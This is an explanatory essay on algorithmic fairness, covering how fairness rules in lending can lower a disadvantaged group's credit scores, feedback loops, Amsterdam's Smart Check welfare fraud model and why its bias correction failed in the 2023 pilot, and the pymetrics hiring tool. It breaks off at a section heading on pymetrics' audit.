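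The bill is now law, and Parallel Parliament's *All 34 Lord Davies of Gower contributions* lists it as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. In *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, which announces a September 2026 campaign meeting, Open Rights Group says that the Metropolitan Police still uses crime prediction tools and that the Home Office plans to invest £115 million in a programme to spread AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales. Open Rights Group is still petitioning for a ban. The civil liberties group Liberty, in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, asks instead for binding rules on the data police may use, independent tests before and during use, and a regulator that can enforce them.

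## Loans, credit scores and fairness rules that can hurt borrowers

Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so the rule a bank uses this year changes the scores of the people it will judge next year. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) found in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that requiring a bank to approve two groups at equal rates, which is meant to protect the disadvantaged group, can lower that group's average score even when lending purely for profit would have raised it.

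### Two break-even points

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. If p is the chance that an applicant will repay, the expected change in score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so it needs a repayment chance of at least 80 percent to break even. Its threshold is higher because a default can cost it the whole amount lent, while a repaid loan earns only the interest.

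For an applicant with a repayment chance between two thirds and 80 percent, a loan loses the bank money on average but raises the applicant's expected score. A bank that maximises profit rejects these applicants. If a fairness rule makes the bank lower its threshold for a group, the first extra loans go to them, and the group's average score rises. Once the threshold drops below two thirds, each further loan lowers the borrower's expected score. If the threshold drops far enough, the group ends up with a lower average score than it started with, which Liu's team call "active harm".

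In this model, a bank that maximises profit cannot cause active harm, because its break-even point is higher than the borrower's. But it can still deny loans to many people who would have benefited.

### Three lending rules

Liu and colleagues compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that also follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates in both groups, while equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Under either rule, the bank picks the most profitable approval thresholds that comply. These may differ between groups, and using different thresholds could face legal challenges.

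In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. It knows each applicant's chance of repaying, and it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Expected change in score | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 20 | 280 | +66 | +0.8 |
| 76% | 20 | 40 | +21 | −0.2 |
| 32% | 60 | 80 | −78 | −2.4 |

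The next table shows the most profitable way to follow each rule. The score changes are averages over the whole group, including people who get no loan.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Score change in A | Score change in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 70% | +13.2 | +46.2 | 240 |
| Equal approval rates | 70% | 70% | −6.0 | +46.2 | 164 |
| Equal approval among those who would repay | 40% | 54% | +17.4 | +35.8 | 186 |

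Equal approval rates hurt group A because the group is small. Each extra percentage point of approvals adds one person from A and four from B. Between approval rates of 40 and 70 percent, the person from A loses the bank 2.4 units, but the four from B earn it 3.2. The bank therefore keeps lending to people in A who will probably default, to keep its good customers in B. If the groups were the same size, it would stop at 40 percent and group A would gain 17.4 points. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that equal approval rates cause active harm if lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's scores and A is a small enough share of the population.

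The second fairness rule does better here because it gives less weight to applicants who are unlikely to repay. When the bank approves the top 40 people in group A, it lends to 64 percent of those in the group who would repay, and it matches that percentage in group B by approving fewer people there.

This rule can also backfire. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people in A have a 96 percent chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 5 percent chance, while half of B has a 96 percent chance and the other half has a 76 percent chance. A profit-maximising bank approves only the people with a 96 percent chance, who make up 30 percent of A and 50 percent of B. They include 89 percent of the people expected to repay in A, but only 56 percent in B. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these shares of expected repayers is to cut approvals in A from 30 percent to about 19 percent, although A already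 had the lower approval rate.

### Results with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. They compared Black people, set at 18 percent of the population, with non-Hispanic white people, set at 82 percent. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

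When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average credit score. Maximising profit raised the score, and equalising approval rates among people who would repay raised it by a similar amount. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered the score.

The same fairness rule can help or harm the disadvantaged group depending on the bank's costs, and it does less harm when the bank has more to lose. If a default loses the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even only when the chance of repayment is 10/11, or about 91 percent, and loans to people who will probably default become very expensive. In the invented example, the bank would then meet the equal-rates rule by approving 40 percent of each group. Group A would gain 17.4 points, but approvals in group B would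 fall from 70 to 40 percent.

The scores were real, but no bank changed its lending, and the results depend heavily on assumptions about how loans affect scores. If a default lowered the borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even point would rise to 80 percent, the same as the bank's. Nobody would then fall between the two, and any loosening of the threshold would lower the group's expected score. With an even larger drop, maximising profit could itself cause active harm. A credit score is only a partial measure of how someone is doing. A loan that pays for urgent repairs may be worth having even if it lowers the borrower's score.

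The experiment also assumes that the bank judges borrowers' chances of repaying correctly. If the bank underestimates those chances for a disadvantaged group, it lends the group too little under all three rules, and pressure to lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues therefore see measurement error as a reason to favour fairness rules, and the case for them is strongest where the scores are biased against the group.

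As an alternative, they suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the invented example, the bank would approve the top 40 people in A and keep its lending to B unchanged. Group A would gain the same 17.4 points as under the second fairness rule, but profit would fall from 240 to 236 rather than to 186. But the bank must know how loans affect scores. If a default actually lowered a score by 300 points, the 20 extra borrowers would lose 15 points each on average.

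### More rounds of lending, and people who respond

Liu and colleagues followed the groups through only one round of lending. They justified this by arguing that institutions review their rules periodically and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the rule. They also assumed that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged and that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the rule. Later studies relaxed these assumptions and often reached different conclusions.

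*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) looks at how lending changes whole populations over time. When lenders maximise returns separately in each group, groups that start at different levels can move further apart. Under the study's assumptions, any of a family of equal-treatment rules makes them converge. This result is more favourable to fairness rules than Liu's, but the two are compatible, because a rule may lower a group's scores at first and still bring the groups together later, and because groups can converge at a low level.

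Repeated lending also makes fairness harder to measure. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes Google simulations that extended Liu's lending problem to many steps. At every step, the bank equalised the two groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay, but the rates were still unequal over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of such applicants in both groups in the first year, and 80 percent in the second. Group A has 100 of them in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 72.5 percent of them in group A but 57.5 percent in group B.

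People may also change their behavior in response to a fairness rule. A 2020 study of repeated decisions, quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, compares two effects of approval. It can help people become better qualified (the "leg-up" effect) or give them less reason to try (the "lack of motivation" effect). Fairness rules help only when the leg-up effect is stronger.

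Lydia Liu, the first author of the lending study, later helped develop a model in which people decide whether to invest in a qualification. Microsoft Research illustrates it with a university that admits students by test score. Qualified students in one group score above 1200, and in the other above 1500. If the university sets its threshold at 1400, students in the first group have less reason to study, because many would be rejected even if qualified. The next year, fewer applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 are qualified, so the university raises its threshold to 1500 and discourages the first group further. Using a separate threshold for each group can help, but when test scores don't perfectly identify who is qualified, it can also keep a group's qualification rate low if it started low. Subsidising the cost of qualifying, such as tuition, raised the disadvantaged group's qualification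 rate in every version of the model.

Applicants can also give up. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated five rounds of lending to 1,000 artificial applicants, each of whom could see the results of ten others. Applicants left if the bank refused them correctly, if it wrongly refused them twice in a row, or if it refused them and they saw that their group was faring worse. The simulation also tested a causal rule, under which an applicant's chance of approval at a chosen future date must not depend on group membership. In the table, unfairness is the gap that has built up between the groups by the fifth round, and zero is perfectly fair.

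| Rule | Unfairness in round five | Applicants remaining in round five | Gap between groups' remaining shares in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.244 | 15.0% | 26.6 points |
| Equal approval rates | 0.610 | 18.0% | 9.4 points |
| Equal approval among those who would repay | 0.329 | 22.4% | 4.2 points |
| Causal rule | 0.053 | 24.2% | 0.8 points |

Without a fairness rule, the disadvantaged group left the simulation much faster. This made the bank look fairer than when the researchers kept everyone in, because the people it had treated worst were no longer counted. Auditors who study only current applicants could overestimate a bank's fairness for the same reason.

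The ranking of the rules is less certain. Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the causal rule had an advantage because its designers built it to reduce the kind of long-term gap the study measured. The simulation also raised one group's financial characteristics by 1.0 in every round and the other's by only 0.2, whatever the bank did. Equal approval rates might look better if the groups' circumstances were not diverging so quickly for reasons unrelated to the bank's decisions.

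A bank could find a simulation to support almost any policy by choosing its assumptions. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) proposes running simulations under many combinations of assumptions to see which ones affect long-term fairness most. Unlike Liu's, its lending model accounts for refused applicants who may apply elsewhere, since each credit check can lower their score a little. A bank that doesn't know the size of this effect can try a range of values. If the results barely change, the bank can measure something else instead.

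Another approach is to build the delayed effect into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user limit the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this type estimate the delayed impact by reweighting the outcomes people experienced after earlier decisions. A lender therefore needs records of those outcomes, which it doesn't have for many applicants.

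### What refused applicants would have done

A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan, so it notices only some of its mistakes. If its model estimates that a group of applicants has a 90 percent chance of repaying, but the true figure is 60 percent, the bank will lend to them, see the defaults and adjust the model. If the model estimates 60 percent and the true figure is 90 percent, the bank will refuse them and never find out that the estimate was too low. Retraining on more loans doesn't help, because the new data also come only from people the bank approved.

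The same gap makes audits harder. To check whether people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, a bank needs to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Srinivasan warns that developers' test data may leave these people out altogether. The bank can estimate the number with its own model, but that may be the model it is auditing.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar problem on an online platform. The platform could learn whether users liked an item only by recommending it to them. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that liked the item more, but stayed poor for much longer for the other group. Predictions for that group eventually improved because noise in the data sometimes led the platform to recommend the item to people it would otherwise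 have passed over.

One remedy is to use credit bureau records, which cover many lenders and may show a bank how the people it refused handled other debts. But those debts may have had different terms, and people whom every lender refused will still be missing.

A bank could also get the same effect as the noise deliberately, by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves one in 50, it can count each of these loans 50 times when it retrains the model. The same kind of reweighting can correct for uneven police patrols.

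Lending at random to people a bank would normally refuse can be expensive. Suppose a bank would refuse 10,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, but lends to 200 of them at random. About 100 will default. If each default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's net loss equals the profit on about 300 repaid loans. Under Liu's assumptions, the 100 defaulters also lose 150 credit score points each. If only 40 of the 200 borrowers belong to a minority group, the estimate of that group's repayment rate will have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

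Choosing people just below the threshold is cheaper. If they have a 75 percent chance of repaying, each loan costs the bank an average of 0.25 units and raises the borrower's expected score by almost 19 points. A trial of 250 such loans would cost about 63 units and measure the group's repayment rate to within about five percentage points. It would show whether the threshold is slightly too high, but not whether the model is badly wrong about people with much lower scores. Smaller loans would limit the damage if those people defaulted, although someone who can repay a small loan may struggle with a larger one.

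### Five kinds of feedback loop

Missing outcomes are one of five kinds of feedback loop that Pagan and colleagues distinguish by which part of the decision process a decision changes. The researchers checked this classification against 24 research papers. All five kinds can occur in lending at the same time.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Type of bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
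| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | Representation |
| Individual | The person's actual circumstances | A loan changes someone's ability to repay later loans | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | A default lowers the credit score | Measurement |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | The bank sees repayment only from people it approved | Representation |
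| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

Representation bias means the data do not reflect the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate but reflect earlier unfair treatment. Measurement bias means a recorded figure misstates what it is supposed to measure, and does so more for some people than others.

Pagan and colleagues class Liu's experiment as a feature loop because it tracks credit scores, which are only a proxy for the ability to repay. If a default leaves someone poorer, a lower score is an accurate warning to the next lender. If the borrower missed payments during a short illness and has since recovered, the lower score understates their ability to repay. A lender could correct the second problem by interpreting the score differently, but that would not make the first borrower better able to repay.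 Borrowers can also game their scores by opening several credit lines, which can improve their recorded inputs without making them more creditworthy.

When a bank charges an applicant more because it considers them risky, the higher charge helps to cause the default the bank predicted. Pre-trial detention creates a similar feedback loop by making a conviction more likely.

Some feedback loops reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, two groups of users were equally interested in an item, but the platform's data understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the platform updated its records with the users' real behaviour, this error shrank almost to nothing. A sampling loop on the same simulated platform increased bias, because users left if they received no recommendation and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. The less interested group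 fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

A credit score can correct itself in the same way as the platform's records. If it understates how reliable a borrower is, each repaid loan makes it more accurate. But the borrower has to get a loan first, so a strict threshold prevents this correction for the people whose scores most understate their reliability.

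## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on the results of investigations into welfare applications, which were the only way the city could learn whether an application was faulty. City staff followed most of the standard advice on fair algorithms. They tested the model for bias before using it, corrected the bias they found, tested again and compared the results with those of their own caseworkers. The correction worked in the tests but failed when the model began to score new applicants.

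The city had reason to be careful. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam later suspended a welfare model that journalists had found to be biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

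In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, aiming for fewer investigations and a higher share that found an error. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

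### A readable model

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Suppose an applicant's earlier benefits contribute +0.5, their assets −0.3 and their number of registered addresses +0.2, and the other inputs contribute nothing. The sum S is 0.4, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−S)) turns into a risk score of 0.60. The city's threshold was 0.56, so the model would flag this applicant. Without the contribution from the addresses, the score would be 0.55 and the model would not flag them. Anyone with access to the model can trace a score this way.

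The model had 15 inputs, including earlier applications and benefits, income, assets and housing. None was a protected attribute. The designers also left out postcodes, which were likely proxies for ethnic background.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff would judge a case "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these records. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Staff had also labelled more than half of the people in the data investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent in their ordinary work. The records described people who had already aroused suspicion, but the model would score every applicant.

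### Choosing which errors to equalise

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

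These comparisons use the false positive share, which is the proportion of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the choice of measure affects the results.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

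The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which was about 40 percent of non-Dutch and 53 percent of Dutch applicants. Staff had therefore labelled about 60 percent of non-Dutch and 47 percent of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. The figures don't show how much of that difference came from the applications and how much from the labelling.

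Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, because an investigation without cause harms people and officials wanted that harm to fall evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share doesn't measure an honest applicant's risk of being flagged, however. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70 percent, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for an honest Dutch applicant. A city that cares most about innocent people could reasonably prefer the false positive rate. The false positive share is easier to defend as a measure of how much unnecessary investigation each community experiences.

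### Reweighting the past investigations

The team knew the project would end if they couldn't remove the bias, so they reweighted the training data by nationality. Among the cases that staff had labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite for the other cases.

Each record's weight is its label's share of all the records divided by that label's share within the record's group. In an invented example of 1,000 records, staff labelled 510, or 51 percent, investigation-worthy.

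| Nationality and label | Records | Share of group | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 45% | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 55% | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 60% | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 40% | 1.23 | 196 |

After weighting, 51 percent of each group counts as worth investigating. An input such as the number of registered addresses then stops working as a proxy for nationality, as postcodes did in the management course example. The city needed people's nationality to calculate the weights but not to score a new applicant, which is an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group.

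In tests, the method nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the team intended. Men remained at a disadvantage because the team had not corrected for sex. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

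The false discovery rates moved further apart, as one would expect if the model stopped flagging the non-Dutch applicants for whom its predictions were least certain. If it dropped eight of its 53 flags per 100 non-Dutch applicants, and four of those eight had been wrong, the false positive share would fall to the Dutch level. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would also fall, from 33 to 30 percent, while the Dutch rate stayed near 40 percent.

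Lighthouse compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. That claim is stronger than the mathematics supports, because a more accurate model can narrow the gaps between groups on several measures at once.

### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists an April start.

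An enforcement officer first checked whether an application flagged by Smart Check deserved investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. A second officer then investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them. The investigations were also hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

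| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024 not to continue.

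openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable summary of the city's final evaluation. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is better documented. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse then published the totals and its code. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, including the way it had split the data for training and testing. The two accounts are closer on bias than they first appear, because de Koning also told reporters only that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

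### Why the correction failed in use

The journalists had the Smart Check model, its inputs and several of its versions, and could calculate the score of an imaginary applicant. They still could not determine from these why the bias changed direction, because that also depended on who applied and how staff judged them.

The extra investigations are the easiest result to explain. In the pilot, wrong flags became much more common relative to missed cases, and Lighthouse concludes that the threshold was too low. The training data make this likely. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance that a case was investigation-worthy among past investigations, half of which were. If only 7 percent of new applications are investigation-worthy and nothing else has changed, the same score means a chance of about 9 percent. A threshold that flagged probable errors in the old data would then flag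 many people who had probably done nothing wrong.

Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse treats the bias as a separate and harder problem, but the two may be connected, because a test at one threshold is a poor guide to fairness at another. If many honest Dutch applicants scored just above 0.56, while the honest non-Dutch applicants the model flagged scored higher, a higher threshold would have cleared mostly Dutch people and changed the gap between the groups again.

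Another possibility is that the applicants had changed. The test applications dated from the pandemic, and those in the pilot came more than a year later. Two groups can have equal false positive shares even when the model makes different kinds of error in each. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 people in each group, mostly because of past addresses in one and earlier benefits in the other. If more of the next year's honest applicants have received benefits before, the second group's share will rise even though the model is the same.

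The correction may also have been slightly too strong. Reweighting pushes a model towards flagging both groups at equal rates, but the rates of wrongful flagging can still differ. With the first model's false discovery rates, flagging 40 percent of each group would have meant wrongly flagging 15.8 percent of Dutch applicants and 13.3 percent of the others. This could explain a modest gap against Dutch applicants, but it doesn't easily explain the change in bias by sex, because the reweighted model still put men at a disadvantage in the tests. Unless that change was due to chance, something other than the weights must have differed between the tests and the pilot.

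With 1,600 applications, the difference may well be due to chance. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of women and 10 percent of men, a relative difference of 22 percent. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so there might be no real difference. If the figures were 24.4 and 20 percent, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap of 4.4 points would just exceed the margin of 4.1. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which makes at least one accidental gap more likely.

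The labels are also subjective, and collecting more applications would not solve that problem. A flag counts as wrong if the staff who check it find nothing worth investigating. If they dismissed flags on women more readily than flags on men, the model would look biased against women even if it had treated both alike. Staff may also have applied a different standard in the pilot than in the test, because the pilot's checks affected real people and the test's had no consequences.

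There is good evidence that the low threshold caused the extra investigations. The totals are not enough to determine whether the bias came from a change in the applicants or a change in how staff applied the label. To find out, at least two people would have to judge the same files independently. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped to rule out chance, but more people would have faced needless investigations in the meantime.

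### Groups nobody corrected for

The team reweighted by nationality alone. Lighthouse found that the first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not noticed, because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

The cause of the side effect is not clear, but reweighting could have produced it. When reweighting makes a model rely less on one input, the model tends to rely more on others. If those other inputs are more common among parents, parents will receive more of the flags. The correction balanced the records only by nationality, so it did not protect other groups.

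Checking more groups would have caught this case, but it isn't a complete solution. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. Suppose there are 100 honest applicants in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 15 Dutch men, 5 Dutch women, 5 migrant men and 15 migrant women. That makes 20 men and 20 women, and 20 Dutch people and 20 migrants. Comparing men with women, or Dutch people with migrants, would show no difference, even though migrant women are three times as likely as migrant men to face a needless investigation.

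Even five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations. The pilot had about 50 applicants for each, so if the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, each combination would have about five mistakes, too few to show whether that group was being treated unfairly. The city could protect the groups it considered most at risk, but it could not promise fairness to every combination.

### Equality that makes some people worse off

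Two groups can end up with the same false positive share in ways that affect people very differently. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 Western applicants and 19 of every 100 non-Western ones. The gap disappears if the non-Western figure falls to 10, if the Western figure rises to 19, or if both move to 14. Only the first change helps one group without harming the other, but all three look the same if only the gap is measured.

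In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many fairness methods "level down", reducing disparities by making better-off groups, and sometimes every group, worse off. They add that researchers seldom report enough to justify this. They propose "levelling up" groups to a minimum standard instead.

Amsterdam's weights made the model less likely to flag people who resembled past non-Western suspects and more likely to flag people who resembled past Western suspects. Some of the equality in the tests may therefore have come from extra mistakes about Western applicants.

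The pilot shows why the total number of people wrongly investigated matters as well as the gap between groups. If caseworkers send 70 of 1,000 applications to investigators and half turn out to be fine, 35 people are investigated needlessly. If a model sends 100 and half are fine, 50 people are. Even if those 50 were spread evenly across groups, the model would still put 15 more people through a needless investigation than the caseworkers did.

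A minimum standard for Smart Check might have required that the model wrongly flag no group more often than caseworkers did. The city could have met it by raising the threshold, but the model would then have missed more faulty applications, leaving some of those applicants with debts later. Such a standard permits some inequality, which one could oppose because investigating mainly migrants marks them as suspects, and sharing the burden evenly would reduce that stigma. That argument can justify moving some investigations from one group to another, but it is a poor reason to increase the total number of investigations.

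### Objections to the project itself

People whom Smart Check would have scored objected to it long before the pilot. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, heard about the plan in late 2021. In response to its questions, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. The council still advised the city to stop in March 2022, saying the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and lacked democratic control.

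Its members also considered the system disproportionate, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a good model catches 80 percent of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 applications, it will flag 24 that are fraudulent and 97 that are not, so four out of five flagged people will not have committed fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt.

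Removing age was not clearly the right choice. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, from the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, a committee advising on how to select Rotterdam welfare recipients for re-examination judged age an acceptable criterion. The committee also rejected a more complex type of model because nobody could adequately explain its selections. Amsterdam's model could be explained adequately, but the Participation Council mostly questioned whether the city should score applicants at all.

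De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and thought its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, gave a different reason: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" City councillors had little say either. They learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, after years of development.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the fairness textbook quoted earlier, makes a theoretical version of this objection. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole process of making a decision, including the organisation, its staff, the people affected and their chances to appeal. A model's statistics show little about what happens to people. He cites research on Kentucky, where a risk score helped white defendants more than Black ones because judges in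 mostly white rural counties became more lenient about bail after its introduction than judges elsewhere. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, so examining the score alone could not have revealed the cause.

In Amsterdam, the harm of a wrong flag depended on what followed it. A quick look at a file does an applicant little harm, while a home visit or a late payment can do a great deal. Two groups with equal false positive shares would still be harmed unequally if investigators visited one group at home and only telephoned the other. Faster checks and easier appeals could have reduced the harm to everyone without changing the model.

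Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their values before they see the trade-offs of each choice. This fits Smart Check, where the city chose its fairness measure and the groups to protect in advance, and only later learned what this meant for parents. He and his co-authors regard fairness measures as warning signs rather than conditions a model must satisfy. Amsterdam's team used them as both. Treating the false positive share as a condition made the team too confident in the reweighted model, but as a warning sign it gave the city grounds to stop the pilot after about 1,600 applications.

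De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could have the same error rates as Smart Check, and its errors could still fall more heavily on some groups, but a false positive might lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary letter.

### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam dropped the model, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision, although it didn't look like one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

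A model calls for caution even if its bias is no worse than the caseworkers', because a mistake in it affects every application, while caseworkers differ from one another and may notice unusual circumstances. But the city had no unbiased process to return to, so the pilot's increase in investigations was a better reason to stop than the existence of bias.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited five years of real decisions in a public employment system, notes that researchers still know little about how algorithms behave inside the public bodies that use them. They often know even less about how people make the same decisions, because few authorities test this as Amsterdam did.

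In a 2024 draft letter to city councillors, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias, because everyone has it. He pointed to the rule that a second employee checks each decision. He also announced a trial in which enforcement staff would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, much as a bank might lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse. The random checks would show how often faults occur among people nobody suspected, who were missing from the investigations that trained Smart Check.

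## A hiring tool that passed its bias audits

Amsterdam officials discovered that their correction had failed by checking the results on new applicants. A company that screens job applicants for many employers can make the same kind of check and still miss a failure if it combines all the employers' results. This happened at pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013 that scored applicants on how they played online games.

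The games come from psychological experiments and measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. In one, players pop balloons. The founders thought they could assess personality better by watching how people behave than by asking them about themselves. Ignoring CVs was also supposed to remove a common source of bias.

### One model for each job

pymetrics built a separate model for each role, in a process that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The employer asked 50 to 100 of its strongest current employees in the role to play the games. pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database, so applicants who played like the strong employees received high scores. By default, the software recommended applicants who scored above the 50th percentile. The target was therefore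 resemblance to an employer's current staff, which may differ from the ability to do the job.

The model's inputs did not include race or sex. To prevent unequal selection, pymetrics assembled a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with each demographic group equally represented. It searched for the combination of game measurements that predicted best while keeping the impact ratio in the bias group at 0.8 or higher (the four-fifths rule). If no model met both standards, the company asked the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or gave up.

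Suppose the search produces three models. The first is 72 percent accurate with an impact ratio of 0.74, the second is 70 percent accurate with a ratio of 0.82, and the third is 66 percent accurate with a ratio of 0.97. pymetrics would release the second model, because under its rules it chose the less biased model only when two models predicted equally well.

pymetrics (2023) said in a white paper that it "proactively" debiased each of its algorithms, and argued that an AI audit should work like the safety tests of a new car.

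### The audit the company paid for

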